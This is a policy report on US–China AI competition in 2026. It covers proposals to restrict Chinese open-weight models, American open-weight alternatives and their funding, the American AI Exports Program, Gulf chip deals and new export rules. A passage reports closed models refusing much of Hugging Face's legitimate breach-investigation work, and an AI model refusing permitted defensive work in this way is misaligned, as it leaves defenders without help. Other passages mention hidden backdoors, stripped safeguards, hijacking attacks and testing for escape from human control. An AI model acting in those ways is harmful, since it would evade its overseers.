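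Like Nvidia, fellow signatories Microsoft and Meta have an interest in the outcome. Microsoft earns money when customers run any developer's models in its data centres, and a broad restriction could also cover the open-weight models that Meta has released. Nvidia is also under political pressure over its dealings with China. According to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws, although $10 billion of its restricted chips had ended up with Chinese companies and the Chinese military.

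OpenAI had signed the letter by 28 July, and Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, asked whether the support was genuine. A ban on Chinese models would probably bring OpenAI customers, so in one respect it signed against its own interest. But it risked little by signing, since the letter takes no position on any particular measure against those models.

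Anthropic did not sign the letter. Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that harmless ones are a public good. He also disputed the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders. He argued that in biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wants the government to keep powerful chips out of China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

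*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* accuses Anthropic of using unproven distillation claims to indirectly eliminate its open-source competitors. Penalties for distillation would hurt Anthropic's cheapest rivals, but the accusation is less convincing because Amodei rejects the measure that would most directly send those rivals' American customers to Anthropic.

The essay proposes that Anthropic take its complaint to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports of products made with stolen trade secrets. That process would at least require evidence. But a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015) that the agency has no power over purely digital imports, so it probably couldn't stop people from downloading the models.

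Anthropic can itself do more about distillation. Stout argues that the company providing a model is best placed to detect mass copying, because it sees the accounts, payments and patterns of requests. Stout thinks banning the resulting models would protect American laboratories from the consequences of their own weak security. Anthropic has since strengthened its defences. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, the company introduced a feature in October that stops users from altering the conversation history, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract.

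### Dean Ball and the strategy of official warnings

Dean Ball helped draft the AI Action Plan at the White House and joined OpenAI in July 2026 as its head of strategic futures. In posts about K3 that month, he said the model's performance could not "be explained away by distillation", as Lawfare reports, and described how the government might keep American companies away from Chinese models without banning them.

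*OpenAI战略未来主管批Kimi K3开源* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how officials could discourage the use of Chinese models without evidence. A body such as the Federal Reserve could issue informal guidance saying that the models might contain backdoors, and the regulatory risk would be enough to make every regulated company avoid them.

IT之家 presented this as public advice to the government, and CEPA wrote that Ball had "advocated" it. Ball said it was a prediction, not a recommendation, and Stout also treats it as one. The entrepreneur Will Manidis accused Ball of hidden protectionism. Ball's wording, as IT之家 reports it, reads like instructions, but people often describe a cynical strategy that way without endorsing it. Ball's new job at a company that sells closed models gave critics a reason to suspect his motives.

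The prediction has been fairly accurate. Officials floated warning letters from financial regulators and intelligence agencies, and in November they were discussing the disclosure rule for companies such as Airbnb. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* calls that plan a "name and shame" campaign.

Manidis's word describes the strategy well, even if it doesn't fit Ball. The government has to give reasons for an openly declared ban, and a court can review them. A vague warning could protect American sellers just as well without anyone proving that the models are dangerous or that Chinese prices are unfair. Banks would respond first because they answer to regulators, while many start-ups could ignore the warning. A warning with published test results would be much easier to defend, since a bank could check whether the problem affected its own use of the model.

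### Restricting by sector, host or behaviour

The House chairmen's proposal would restrict Chinese models only in sectors where failures are dangerous and replacement is slow, so most companies could keep using them. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, whose author formerly led AI diplomacy at the State Department, objects that code doesn't stay within one sector, since code written for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor. That is true, but the contractor should check the code whoever wrote it, because American models also write insecure code.

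The essay argues for starting with companies that offer Chinese models to customers, such as cloud providers and coding platforms. These companies would test the models against government standards, voluntarily at first, and federal purchasing rules could later make the standards binding. Customers may now get very little assurance. For example, Microsoft's documentation says that models it doesn't sell directly, including the Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and leaves the testing to the customer.

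Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy, argues that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, not on who made the model. That is true of data risks, but not of political slant or insecure code. The argument suggests a much narrower restriction, under which the government could keep sensitive work off services that run in China and still let American companies host the same models.

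The third approach is to apply the same rule to models from every country. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes allowing any model onto the American market if it passes tests for the risks of cyberattack, biological weapons and escape from human control, and withdrawing it if later tests find a problem. It notes that China already requires approval before anyone offers a model to the public in China, though it tests for political content. Such a rule would be much harder to dismiss as protectionism because it would also keep dangerous American models off the market.

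It would also be hard to design. If a model had to keep its safeguards after users altered it, almost every highly capable open-weight model would fail, including American ones. If it only had to behave well as published, users could remove its safeguards after it passed. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says that no Chinese model would come close to meeting a proper standard. That may be too pessimistic, given how well GLM-5.2 resisted known hijacking attacks. But no test can rule out a hidden backdoor, so even a model that passed would be a poor choice for controlling a power station.

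Limits by sector are therefore the easiest to justify now, but tests of how models behave would be a fairer basis for any wider restriction. The government already tests some Chinese models, and *Test, Standardize, Restrict* estimates that a strong programme to test them regularly would cost $60 million a year. According to the paper, government evaluators tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in 2025, but the Commerce Department held back the results for months. A testing law would need to set a deadline for publishing results as well as provide funding.

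## Can American open-weight models replace Chinese ones?

Restricting Chinese models would harm American companies less if they could switch to an American model that they can also download and alter. In late 2026 they could probably do so for many routine jobs, but the leading open-weight models were all Chinese, so companies that needed the strongest one could not switch.

### The American models

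Most of the well-known American open-weight models are much smaller than the leading Chinese ones:

| Developer | Model | Parameters in the largest version | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss (August 2025) | 117 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 (from December 2025) | About 500 billion, as announced | Nvidia's own |
| Google | Gemma 4 (April 2026) | 31 billion | Apache 2.0 |
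| Allen Institute for AI | Olmo 3 (November 2025) | 32 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Meta | Llama 4 (April 2025) | 400 billion | Meta's own |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 (December 2024) | 14 billion | MIT |
| Arcee AI | Trinity Large (January 2026) | 400 billion | Apache 2.0 |

*US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a November Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, lists two newer models, Muse Glimmer from Meta and Inkling from the start-up Thinking Machines.

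American open-weight models do not always have looser licences than Chinese ones. The Apache and MIT licences let anyone use, change and sell a model with very few conditions, which is an advantage over Kimi K3, whose licence requires large hosting companies to negotiate with Moonshot. But DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, and Meta requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission to use its models.

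The Allen Institute, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, also publishes its training data and code, so outsiders can search the data for poisoned documents. They can't do this with most open-weight models from either country.

### How they compare

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranks open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters. On 20 November 2026 the top twelve in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models* were all Chinese. They included:

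| Model | Developer | Score | Parameters (used for each token) | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 341 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | $1.54 |
| Hy4 | Tencent | 327 | 774 billion (50 billion) | $0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 324 | 552 billion (16 billion) | $0.18 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | 323 | 753 billion (40 billion) | $0.90 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Alibaba | 320 | 180 billion (6 billion) | $0.09 |

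The minimum size excludes gpt-oss, Gemma, Olmo and Phi. Llama 4 and Trinity Large are big enough to qualify, but neither reached the top twelve.

The cost of running these models depends heavily on how many parameters they use for each token. The largest gpt-oss model uses about 5 billion, slightly fewer than Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, so a host should be able to offer it at a similar price. The main American disadvantage is therefore that customers get a less capable model for their money.

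American developers quickly lost their lead in open-weight models. In early 2025, the think tank IFP counted about 30 million monthly downloads of Meta's models from Hugging Face, twice as many as DeepSeek's. By that summer, according to *High stakes for nations in the great AI race*, many Chinese models were better than Gemma 3 and Llama 4, then the best American ones. At the end of April 2026, the three leading models in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) were Chinese.

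An American model doesn't have to top a ranking to replace a Chinese one, though. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, says in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less than frontier ones. A mid-sized American model could probably summarize Airbnb's support calls. Anysphere would find it harder to switch, because it chose Moonshot's model as the best base for a coding product.

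Some customers would also accept a weaker model to avoid a Chinese one. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted by Understanding AI, says people vastly underestimate how many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek, even on their own machines, because the models are Chinese.

Chinese developers also benefit from what others have built on their models. *Two Loops*, a paper for a congressional commission, reports more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face (Luong, 2026). An engineer who starts with Qwen can often find a version already adapted to a similar job, while a new American model would start without these adapted versions.

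### Who pays for training

A company that publishes its model's weights lets competitors sell the same model. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October brief from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, explains that competition among hosts pushes the price of an open-weight model towards the cost of computing. Low prices are good for customers but leave little money for training.

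Suppose a model costs $200 million to train and $1 per million tokens to run. If the developer keeps it closed and charges $5, it earns $4 per million tokens and recovers the training cost after selling 50 trillion tokens. If it publishes the weights and competition lowers the price to $1.10, it has to sell 2,000 trillion tokens, and many of its customers will buy from other hosts.

A developer of open-weight models therefore usually needs another source of money. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, regardless of who developed the models. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and Microsoft and Google can rent out the computers that run the models. The Allen Institute relies on donors and grants. Start-ups spend investors' money and hope to sell hosting or customisation later.

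Publishing a model's weights can also make up for a developer's shortage of computers. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because demand had overwhelmed its capacity (Krywko 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Once it published the weights, other companies could serve the customers Moonshot had turned away and make K3 better known at their own expense.

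Anthropic and OpenAI have much less to gain from opening their models, because they make most of their money by selling access to them. They also fear distillation, which the Manhattan Institute's brief gives as one reason leading laboratories don't open even their older models. A competitor with the weights could generate unlimited answers on its own computers, and the developer couldn't stop it by closing accounts.

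July's industry letter compares open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet (Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*). The comparison is weaker on funding, because thousands of programmers can each improve a small part of an operating system, but somebody has to pay for most of a model's training before anyone can use it.

### What the government has offered

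The AI Action Plan of July 2025 said America needed leading open models, but left each developer to decide whether to release one. It asked agencies to give researchers and start-ups better access to computing power and to encourage small businesses to adopt open models, but provided no money. A month later the National Science Foundation committed $75 million to the Allen Institute's open models for science, and Nvidia added $77 million.

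Open models have not consistently been a high priority since then. In August 2026 the White House named 15 technologies as critical to national security, and open-weight AI was not among them (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

Senior officials also differ in emphasis. In Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick compared American models to a teacher and Chinese models to a student, who "can't be in the lead, because they're learning from the teacher". Even if Lutnick is right, most customers don't need the leading model. Two weeks later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that developing more open-source AI in America was key to competing with China, according to Revell's *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (2026).

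The Open-Source AI Leadership Act is the main bill on the subject. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced it as H.R. 10152 on 27 August, and a House subcommittee passed it on 1 September. It would direct the Commerce Department to identify what prevents people from adopting American open models and to work with companies to remove those barriers. The department would also publish assessments of leading models from foreign adversaries and compare their cost and performance with those of American models.

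Rep. Gabe Evans (2026) lists no funding in the bill for training models. Public comparisons could still help a company that wants to switch to an American model but doesn't know which one would meet its needs. The bill next needs approval from the full Energy and Commerce Committee, and this Congress has only weeks left.

In their November report, the House chairmen concluded that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. The Jerusalem Post reports that they asked President Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to direct agencies to use their products. The story includes no budget for either request.

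A rough calculation shows how much computing a competitive model might need. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter used, per token of training text:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion parameters for each token (N). Moonshot's training data is not public, but if the model were trained on 30 trillion tokens (D), training would take about 1.9 × 10²⁵ calculations (C). A chip that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second would need about 13 million hours, which at $3 an hour comes to about $39 million. Failed experiments, later training and salaries could cost several times as much. Federal computing could therefore help a start-up substantially, though it would help Nvidia or Google much less.

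Asking agencies to use American open models would help developers less directly. An agency could download the weights for free or rent the model from a cloud company, and the developer might earn nothing either way. To make sure the developer earned money, the government would have to pay it for something else, such as support or customisation.

Prizes would avoid this problem. IFP proposed in early 2025 that agencies offer them only to Americans, for open models that are highly reliable, demonstrably free of backdoors and hard to misuse. It also proposed free public hosting for American open models. But it warned that policies favouring American models are hard to design, because most users can switch easily and foreign developers can use open datasets too.

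The Manhattan Institute's brief proposes a trade that would need little public money. The leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including distillation. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent tests of the risks. Customers could plan around a schedule, which they can't do with occasional releases. A laboratory could decline, however, if it thought its weights were worth more than the legal protection.

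### The safety dispute

Like Chinese open weights, American ones can't be recalled once released. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the companies that signed the July letter conceded this. American open models are also exempt from the August review framework.

An American release can also help foreign rivals. In 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese military described a tool for military intelligence that they had built on an early Llama model, although Meta's licence prohibited military use.

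Supporters of open models reply that dangerous capabilities are available anyway. That argument is now strong for hacking, because anyone can download K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks. A new American model with the same skills would add little to what an attacker already has. The argument doesn't apply to a model that is better than anything available, or to one with dangerous skills in another field, such as biology.

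Developers can also try to keep an open model's dangerous abilities below the frontier. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and reported that it still fell short of what the company calls "High" capability. Users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so this is a much better test than checking whether the model refuses requests, though OpenAI was judging its own product.

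Another method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training small models. The models remained poor at the subject even after further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, but they could still use dangerous information included in the prompt.

Hacking ability is harder to remove because it relies on the programming skills that customers want. Zhipu says that GLM-5.3's hacking ability emerged from work on coding. An American developer that limited its model's ability to find software flaws might also make the model worse at fixing them.

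Waiting to publish a model's weights reduces the danger but makes the model less competitive. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November. If Anthropic published the weights of Mythos 5 a year after its release, attackers would gain little, but customers would already have had a comparable Chinese model for seven months. If it had published them in September, it would have beaten Moonshot by two months, but attackers would also have had the weights of a model this capable two months sooner. A late release would mainly suit the customers Lambert describes, who won't use a Chinese model.

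*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) calls for the government to make safer open models a national priority so that the United States doesn't cede the field to China. Such models could protect the businesses that adopt them, for example by being harder to hijack. They would do little to stop criminals, who can keep using whichever model has the weakest safeguards.

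Open models can also help defenders, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the July break-in. The closed models Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work, according to Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, and the company instead used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had published. Anthropic could meet some of this need by approving more security teams for Mythos, but a company already under attack may not have time to apply.

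## What is the government doing to sell American AI abroad?

The government has done more to promote American AI abroad than to support open-weight models at home. It now markets complete AI systems to foreign buyers, from chips to applications, and has negotiated separate chip deals with Gulf governments. As recently as January 2025, it was planning to ration advanced chips by country.

### From country caps to export promotion

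The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy advanced chips with few limits. About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy almost none. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the Gulf states, faced a cap on how many they could buy.

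The cap used total processing performance (TPP), the usual measure in American chip controls:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A country in the middle tier could import 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders didn't count towards the cap, and companies that accepted strict security conditions could exceed it.

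The rule also required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to most countries. The licence requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold the FRONTIER Act uses, and exempted open-weight models.

Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, arguing that it would burden American companies and damage relations with the countries in the middle tier. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the rule eighteen months later in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also imposed new limits on chips abroad. In the meantime Commerce still required licences for some destinations, including the Gulf, and handled the largest sales there one government at a time.

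The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was based on the concern that countries unable to buy American AI would buy Chinese AI instead. According to MeriTalk, the plan called for the Commerce and State departments to work with industry on "secure, full-stack AI export packages" for allies. President Trump signed Executive Order 14320 the same day, directing Commerce to set up a programme to choose and promote these packages.

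### What a package must contain

Commerce launched the American AI Exports Program in October 2025 and asked the public how it should work. It then accepted proposals from 1 April to 30 June 2026. The International Trade Administration, the Commerce agency that runs the programme, set out the rules for applicants in a Federal Register notice, *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team of companies that offers a package to foreign markets and does not yet need a buyer.

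Every package must cover five layers:

| Layer | What it includes | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, storage, networking, cloud services | US content of at least 51 percent counts in the package's favour |
| Data | Data pipelines and labelling systems | No member based in, or controlled from, a country of concern |
| Models | AI models and systems | Owner at least 51 percent American, with an exception for some open-weight models |
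| Security | Protection for the models and systems | Same as for data |
| Applications | Software for fields such as health care, farming or defence | Same as for data |

Companies from "countries of concern", a legal category that includes China, can't be members, subcontractors or local partners in any consortium. The notice seems to allow some hardware that these companies supply indirectly, because applicants must disclose it.

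One company, the "anchor member", submits the proposal and deals with the government. It must be an American company with its main place of business in the United States, and it cannot be a subsidiary of a foreign group. The largest supplier in each layer must belong to the consortium. Otherwise companies can organise themselves as they like, and one company can join several consortia.

The hardware test counts value created by manufacturing in the United States, so a package built around an American company's chips can still fail. Nvidia is American, but many of its chips are made in Taiwan. Suppose the hardware in a package costs $100 million, with $60 million spent on Taiwanese-made chips and $40 million on American-made servers and equipment. If none of the chips' value counts as American, US content is 40 percent and the package fails the test. Commerce may then ask for changes, but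 it can still select the package if it decides this is in the national interest.

The condition on models restricts Chinese products more than any rule that applies to private companies at home. Commerce will not select a consortium that offers an open-weight model developed by a Chinese company, which excludes Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek. It is unclear from the notice whether this also excludes an American model built on Chinese weights, such as Anysphere's Composer 2. Open-weight models from friendlier countries can qualify if a majority-American company deploys, adapts, secures and supports them, so a consortium could include one from the French company Mistral.

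In exceptional cases, a foreign company can be the main hardware supplier or provide the models. Commerce calls such a company a "National Champion Enterprise" and allows this only in a package for the company's own country. A South Korean chipmaker, for example, might be the main hardware supplier in a package for South Korea, but not in one for Vietnam.

Applicants must also name at least one target country or region and describe the foreign competition there. Commerce prefers markets where American diplomacy could decide whether a buyer chooses American or Chinese technology, but it can select packages for other markets too.

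### What selection brings

Commerce decides after consulting the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. It doesn't rank proposals or limit the number it selects. A selected package goes on a public menu that American officials show to foreign governments and companies, and it may receive one or more of the following:

- introductions to foreign officials, and support in competing for particular contracts
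- a place at the programme's events
- priority in the review of related export licence applications
- priority referral to federal agencies that lend, invest or insure.

The notice states that selection does not guarantee a licence, financing or any particular diplomatic help. Selected companies get better access to officials, but the notice also lets the government support a competing consortium, or an American company outside the programme, for the same contract. The foreign buyer can still choose another supplier.

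For chips, the most useful benefit may be a faster licence review, though the licence could still be refused. In the notice, the government asks applicants to identify likely export-control problems in advance, which should save time once they find a buyer.

### The first 33 packages

Companies submitted 78 applications to the US AI export program, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported that this was three times as many as officials had expected, and that some officials warned the Commerce and State departments had too few staff for the work.

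Commerce had intended to check each application within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days. On that timetable, even applications filed on the last day could have had an answer by late September, but Commerce did not name the first 33 packages until 16 November. By then it was calling the scheme the American SI Exports Program, using the new term that Executive Order 14434 requires.

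Salesforce, the business software company, leads one of the 33 consortia. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes a package that runs on Salesforce's own cloud platform, with data management from Informatica. Its AI agents use Salesforce's models and some from other companies. Since cloud services count as part of the hardware layer, a foreign ministry could use a package like this without importing any advanced chips. The ministry would also depend on continued access to a service that an American company controls, and foreign users of Fable 5 lost that kind of access in June.

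Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so it is hard to tell how much new business the programme will bring the company. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) had warned in June, in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, against simply approving deals that companies would pursue anyway.

A second route opened for applications on 30 November. An "on-demand" consortium applies for help with a particular sale and doesn't have to offer all five layers. 财联社's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, quotes Commerce as inviting applications for specific opportunities based on identified demand abroad. This should suit a company whose prospective customer, such as a hospital system in Kenya, wants diagnostic software but doesn't need a data centre. It also makes the programme's effect easier to judge, because one can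 check whether each proposed sale went through.

### The agencies behind the programme

The Commerce Department's National SI Center receives the proposals and coordinates the government's response. It was named the National AI Center when the call for proposals came out in April. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes it as the "primary national gateway" for exporting American SI technology. Commerce's trade officers abroad and the State Department's diplomats then present the packages to buyers, according to a note by the law firm Baker Botts, *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*.

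Commerce has little money to lend, so the financing would come mainly from two other agencies. The Export-Import Bank lends to foreign customers who buy American goods and services, or guarantees their loans from private banks. The Development Finance Corporation invests in projects abroad, lends to them and insures them against political risks such as expropriation. It works mainly in poorer countries, so it is more likely to help with a data centre in Kenya than one in Germany. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* explains that the government coordinates this support through the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, an interagency committee that the Secretary of State chairs.

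Each lender still applies its own legal limits and credit standards. A selected consortium gets a faster introduction to the Export-Import Bank, but the bank can turn it down like any other applicant.

The State Department also runs Pax Silica, a coalition it launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Israel were among the early members, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and India joined in early 2026. The coalition deals more with where its members get their materials than with finding customers for American models. In August 2026 the State Department started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

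Membership doesn't guarantee easy access to chips. Three months after that programme began, BIS imposed a new licence requirement on five countries, including Singapore.

### Chip deals in the Gulf

The largest sales so far have come from agreements between governments, which began a year before the export programme accepted its first application. In May 2025 President Trump visited the UAE and announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, led by the Emirati company G42. The press reported at the time that the plan was to supply up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. The UAE also promised to fund US data centres at least as large as those it builds at home.

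Actual approvals came more slowly. In November 2025 Commerce allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. In July 2026 it removed the licence requirement for the UAE government and approved companies. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists G42, its subsidiary Core42, Amazon, Apple and xAI among those that benefit. Commerce gave largely political reasons, citing decades of cooperation against Iran and the UAE's role during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February.

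G42 plans a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE within the campus, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported that the first phase was complete on 8 December 2026, with two buildings and 200 megawatts of capacity. That is a fifth of Stargate UAE's planned capacity and 4 percent of the whole campus's.

A completed building may not yet be full of chips. A GB300 needs roughly 2 to 2.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so 200 megawatts could run 80,000 to 100,000 of them. The 35,000 chips approved for G42 in 2025 would use less than half that capacity. Approved buyers no longer need licences, so the public can't use licence approvals to estimate how many more chips have arrived.

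Saudi Arabia has a similar deal. In November 2025, Commerce gave the state-backed company Humain the same approval as G42, to buy up to 35,000 GB300s. That month, Humain and Elon Musk's company xAI announced plans for a 500-megawatt data centre in the kingdom. The approval does not mean the chips have been delivered. At 2 to 2.5 kilowatts each, 35,000 chips would use less than a fifth of the planned data centre's power.

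Qatar reached its agreement on 23 November 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for Qai, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies run in Qatar. The terms cover physical security, remote access and checks on customers' identities, and BIS will monitor compliance. Commerce values the exports at "tens of billions of dollars", but the figure depends on how many chips the buyers order.

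Qai's share alone is twice the number of H100s that the Diffusion Rule would normally have allowed the whole country. The difference in computing power is larger, because newer chips are several times as powerful as H100s. Under both policies, buyers had to accept security conditions to get large numbers of chips. The current administration negotiates the numbers with each government, which lets it reward a useful ally but leaves other countries unsure how many chips they could get.

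The Gulf projects carry risks because they are close to Iran and depend heavily on Nvidia. Combs (2026), in *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*, reported that Nvidia said in October the conflict had not changed its plans in the region. But Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, warned in November that turmoil at the company could complicate the projects.

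G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants the UAE to sell AI services to other countries. American chips in Abu Dhabi would then serve customers whom the United States did not choose, so officials need to know who is renting the computers as well as who owns them.

### New limits on chips abroad

Chinese companies cannot freely import advanced American chips, but they had been able to rent the same chips in other countries' data centres because BIS did not treat remote computing as an export. BIS addressed this problem in a rule it released in mid-November, within about a day of Commerce naming the first export packages. The rule took effect on 19 November.

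The new rule mostly avoids that position by requiring a licence for the chips. It applies when the supplier knows that a data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule's text covers data centres anywhere that serve these companies, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes it as a limit on data centres in the embargoed countries.

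The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100 chips at 15,800 TPP each. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips of similar processing speed to train its V3 model in 2024, so a Chinese company could not rent a comparable cluster from one of these data centres without triggering the rule. A company could still rent fewer chips, and might try to split a large rental among several providers. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

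Data centres must check who owns and controls their customers. A data centre that has already bought its chips needs a licence when it starts serving a Chinese company on this scale. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to keep serving them. BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule does not ban all large rentals.

The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

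Under this exemption, Amazon can put Nvidia chips in its own Malaysian data centre without a licence under this part of the rule, but a Malaysian cloud company needs US government approval to buy the same chips. American companies are easier for BIS to inspect and punish, which is a good reason to treat them differently. But the exemption also gives them an advantage over local competitors, and customers in these countries may find it easier to rent American computing power than to own it. A consortium in the export programme could get a quicker decision on a licence for a Malaysian buyer, but approval isn't guaranteed.

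Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower standing in the export-control system. On 23 November, the day of the Qatar agreement, BIS added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List over concerns about chip diversion. Three of them have "Megaspeed" in their names, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026).

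## What would lead other countries to adopt American AI?

The export programme promotes American AI as one system, but foreign users mostly choose each part separately. A South Korean programmer may pay for ChatGPT, rent Nvidia chips from Amazon and build a product on Alibaba's Qwen. Whether the world is adopting American AI therefore depends on which part is counted.

### Who uses what

American companies dominate chatbots, cloud computing and chips. Chinese developers lead in open-weight models.

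| Measure | American | Chinese | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to chatbot websites, August 2025 | About 93% | About 7% | Phone apps, and models inside other products |
| Tokens through OpenRouter, 21–27 September 2026 | 14.2 trillion | 62.2 trillion | Customers who buy directly from a developer |
| Downloads from Hugging Face in 2026, to August | Google 418 million, Meta 227 million | Qwen 2,045 million | Whether anyone uses the copy |
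| Cloud infrastructure spending, spring 2026 | 67% (three largest companies) | Small: Alibaba is about a quarter of Google's size | Computers that customers own |
| High-end AI chips, 2026 (projected) | Most of the remainder | About 13% | Differences in power between chips |

The chatbot shares come from a RAND study, *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), which compared traffic to seven American and thirteen Chinese websites. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) summarises the method. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the Chinese share rose from 3 to 13 percent in two months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by August. Chinese sites did best in developing countries and in countries with close ties to Beijing.

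Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) put DeepSeek's market share at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus and 43 percent in Russia, and estimated that Africans used it two to four times as much as people elsewhere. Microsoft, which sells competing products, bases these figures on data from its own software, so they are less precise where most people only have a phone. One reason for the pattern is that DeepSeek was often the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese companies, according to ClickOrlando (2026).

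The OpenRouter figures in *Chinese models lead in weekly global AI usage* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, and the chatbot figures can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because ordinary people visit ChatGPT while developers send huge volumes of automated work to cheap models. Token counts are also a poor guide to spending. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the most used model that week, processed 19.6 trillion tokens, which comes to only about $3.5 million at the price of $0.18 per million given earlier.

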